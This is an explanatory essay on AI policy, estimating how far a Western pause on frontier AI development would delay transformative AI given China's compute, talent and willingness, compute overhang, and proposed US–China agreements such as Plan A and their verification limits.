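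Other countries probably wouldn't reach transformative AI first, because AI systems that do research run on chips. A LessWrong post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a company with a tenth of the research compute would take about six times as long to get through the period in which AI accelerates AI research, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to eight. If speed scaled with the square root of compute, it would take 3.2 times as long. The company can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, and it also has less compute for training. A better algorithm improves only the training done after its discovery, so the company can't make up for small training runs by finding better methods later.

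The leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, rather than ten times. Scaling the post's estimate to that gap implies that the Chinese laboratory's own research runs at about 38% of the American speed (range roughly 30% to 50%). The estimate depends partly on a poll of AI researchers about how much experiments matter, but it falls within the range that seemed plausible on other grounds.

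### If compute, talent or willingness is the bottleneck

In the same example, the delay varies widely depending on what holds AI progress back. The next table shows the delays, assuming that speeds are constant, China can copy what the West had built before the halt, and the West restarts at full speed. Only the first of the four paces comes from an estimate.

| What limits progress | China's own pace | Delay and first arriver, one-year halt | Three-year halt | Permanent halt |
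|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.38 | 12 months, West | 36 months, West | 49 months, China |
| Talent | 0.9 | 9 months, China | 9 months, China | 9 months, China |
| Willingness, and China loses interest | 0.2 | 12 months, West | 36 months, West | 9 years, China |
| Willingness, and China commits itself | 1 | 6 months, China | 6 months, China | 6 months, China |

If compute is the bottleneck, a halt works roughly as its supporters hope. The West can stop for three years and still arrive first, delaying the first arrival by the full three years. But if compute keeps growing on both sides, China would arrive first, around month 39, for a delay of 15 months. The West would restart in month 36 and arrive around month 41 or 42. If chip controls held Chinese compute to one doubling a year while Western compute grew as before, China would need until about month 57. The West would then arrive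 first, with a delay of 17 or 18 months.

If talent is the bottleneck, the objection about China is largely right, because Chinese researchers don't need extra chips. At a pace of 0.9, which allows for China having fewer people with frontier experience, China finishes in month 33. Extending the halt from one year to ten then adds nothing to the delay.

If willingness is the bottleneck, the result depends on how Beijing and the Chinese laboratories react. The 0.2 comes from the earlier example, in which discovering an advance costs five times as much as copying one and nobody raises the budget. That follower would take 11 years to arrive. If the halt persuaded China to match the West's former effort, and money could buy everything it needed, the delay would shrink to six months, which is how far behind China was. Western willingness matters too, because investors who left during a halt might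 not return as soon as it ended.

### When the delay shrinks or reverses

Chips moving to China would shorten the delay from a Western halt more than researchers moving there. In the compute world, doubling a Chinese laboratory's compute would raise its pace from 0.38 to about 0.65, and the delay from a permanent halt would fall from 49 months to about 20. A three-year halt would no longer keep the West ahead. Nvidia could more than double China's stock of chips by redirecting a tenth of its 2026 output there. In the talent world, experienced Western researchers might raise China's pace from 0.9 to 1, which would shorten the nine-month delay by only three months. Bitcoin miners moved their machines quickly after China's ban, which is another reason to worry more about hardware.

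To eliminate the delay, China would have to do 30 months of work in 24, averaging 1.25 times the West's pace before the halt. By the square-root rule, that takes about 1.56 times the leading American laboratory's research compute. At the end of 2025, China would have needed 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 70% of all the AI chips in the country. If OpenAI's research compute triples in 2026, the requirement rises to about 4.1 million, while China's old stock plus Huawei's output comes to 2.9 million. A halt could therefore bring the date forward only if it set off an enormous Chinese project and China also got many more foreign chips.

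Such a project is conceivable, and the AI Futures Project includes one in its scenario, but it counts against a restriction only if the restriction would cause it. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that an American race for a decisive advantage might itself provoke a matching Chinese project or, in extreme circumstances, a pre-emptive attack. If American racing would lead China to build the project anyway, a restriction can't be blamed for it.

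China might not speed up even if the United States stopped frontier development. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of spending about ten years catching up on chips and accepting models one or two years behind America's in the meantime.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress once the pause ends, making the delay shorter than the pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates this effect for a single laboratory that would take 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that surpasses top experts at virtually everything. The calculation assumes that compute doubles every six months.

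If the laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start, it has four times as many chips when it resumes. It could follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it goes back to using half, it moves faster than it would have done and finishes only 5.2 months late. For a pause of d months at the start of a stretch that normally takes T₀ months, the final delay in months is

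12 × log₂[1 + (2^(d/12) − 1) × 2^(−T₀/12)].

In the 24-month example used here, a one-year pause at the start would delay the finish by just under four months. Later pauses cause longer delays because the laboratory has less work left over which to make up time. By Gan's equations, a one-year pause starting in month 12 of the 18 would delay the finish by about nine months.

The formula never gives a negative number. A laboratory that pauses ends up with the same chips it would have had without the pause but has done less research with them, so an overhang can't by itself make transformative AI arrive sooner. A pause could do so only if it increased the supply of chips or brought in new competitors who stayed after it ended.

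The main harm of an overhang is that it leaves less time at the end. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the gain in capability takes about three months at full speed, but only about two after a one-year pause at the start. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues more generally that a pause that ends before the critical period begins may leave people with the same amount of time in that period, or less. It argues that governments would do better with limits they can tighten or loosen, such as a cap on AI development that rises at an adjustable rate.

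The length of the delay also depends on which work stops. Lifland calculates that postponing a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Making a company wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, because the wait recurs with every model.

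Whether an overhang makes a pause more dangerous is a separate question from timing. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which accumulates each month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how much capability increases. To isolate the effect of timing, he assumes that safety research achieves nothing during the pause.

Even then, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from an assumed 75%, because the laboratory spends an extra year with a relatively weak model and then less time with each of the more dangerous ones. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the laboratory spends that year with an already dangerous model.

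This result depends on the assumption that each unit of progress is no more dangerous when it comes quickly than when it comes slowly. Gan acknowledges that a pause could be harmful if the faster progress afterward gives people too little time to notice problems. The model also doesn't include a rival, so it can't show what would happen if China caught up during the year.

### Fewer ideas to copy and less money

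In the example, China would arrive in month 30 if the West carried on and China stayed six months behind. If the West stops and China's own pace is a half, China arrives in month 56. The whole 26-month delay comes from China no longer having new Western work to copy.

Pacing can also delay the first arrival, without giving up the West's lead. Suppose the West moves at half speed and China's own pace is 0.38. The West still arrives first, in month 48, which is 24 months later than it would have at full speed, and China stays slightly behind. A permanent halt would delay the first arrival twice as long, but China would arrive first. If China's own pace were 0.9, it would overtake a West moving at half speed and arrive around month 33.

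A restriction might also reduce investment in chips everywhere. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes from a model that if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. A level of ability 24 months away would then be 48 months away. Comparisons of different-sized models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families support part of the paper's theory, since task length rises with training compute as expected.

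That comparison is little evidence of how investors would behave. And if chipmakers could sell their unsold chips to China, less Western investment might not lengthen the delay at all.

### Plan A and other agreements with China

If China accepted the same halt and kept to it, the delay would no longer depend on China's pace. In the example, a joint three-year halt delays arrival by 36 months in every world, if speeds stay constant. That is four times the delay the West could achieve alone in the talent world, but no more than it could achieve alone in the compute world. The case for negotiating is therefore strongest in the conditions that also make the objection about China strongest.

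The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 that describes what its creators think governments should do. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, but the AI Futures Project says it would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. Thomas Larsen, one of the creators, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

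Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make.
2. They locate the existing chips through customer records, electricity use and inspections.
3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can audit.
4. They set a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it together.
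5. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the most capable humans and use those systems to work on safety.

The ten-year delay applies to superintelligence. In the scenario, transformative AI arrives much earlier, because the permitted systems already change the economy. By 2033 the government pays every American a dividend of $25,000 a year, and annual growth later exceeds 100%. If AI would otherwise have transformed the economy by about 2030, the agreement delays the transformation by only a few years.

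China has a plausible motive for signing. It worries about some of the same dangers, and because it is currently behind, an enforced tie would be an improvement. This also explains why Americans who expect to win might refuse, since a pause of several years would deprive them of a lead they could have used.

The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The square-root rule gives a roughly similar result, since a project with 1.5% of the compute would move at 12% of normal speed and take 16 years to do two years' work. But a leak of better methods from the permitted programme would shorten that time considerably.

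Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement also disagreed about whether talent can replace compute. One thought researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to make controls on large data centres useless, and wanted to restrict the spread of new ideas. Others replied that most algorithmic progress depends on scale, and that Plan A also tries to slow research. Another commenter would rely mainly on limiting the supply of chips, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

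Scher and colleagues want a stricter agreement, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. Besides banning the largest training runs, it would require approval for runs above 10^22 operations and forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. They think it could postpone superintelligence for decades. They also expect that if only the United States and China made a deal, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years, so they want enforcement everywhere.

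A fixed limit on training runs also weakens as algorithms improve, so Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that experts lower it over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a run at the 10^24 limit would achieve what had previously taken about 12 times as much compute. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent ban would almost certainly collapse within years or decades and would give secret projects more time to succeed.

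None of these agreements exists. IFP, the think tank whose chip projections Alexander used, more modestly recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance.

### How long an agreement could hold

In his paper on agreements, Gan argues that a joint pause by the United States and China has a time limit. Compute keeps growing while both countries comply, so the later China starts cheating, the less time it needs to reach the frozen American frontier. In his main case, China would need 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The United States would have to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

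Suppose inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and China needs w months to draw level. They catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)] ≈ 0.38.

As w shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9 of the pause, when w falls below 6.9 months. If both countries also commit to equal safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement stays worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the monitoring cost extends this to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start.

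Gan chose these values for illustration, so the exact months mean little, but the effect of China's strength is more informative. If China's own research runs at 0.42 of the American pace, close to the 0.38 above, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 2.5. If monitoring cost half as much, the limit would be roughly month 18. A stronger China makes an agreement more valuable for delaying transformative AI but also harder to sustain.

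Plan A could last much longer than this suggests, because Gan assumes that a cheating country can secretly use its whole normal research programme. If inspectors watch 98.5% of the chips, they would notice. Open withdrawal would then be the greater danger, since each country would have years of new chips on its own soil. The AI Futures Project worries that this could cause a very fast race once an agreement ended, and it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. Limiting the number of new chips would be a gentler way to address the same problem. In Gan's model, the limit comes at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months and at month 18.9 if it doubles every six, so slower growth should give inspectors more time.
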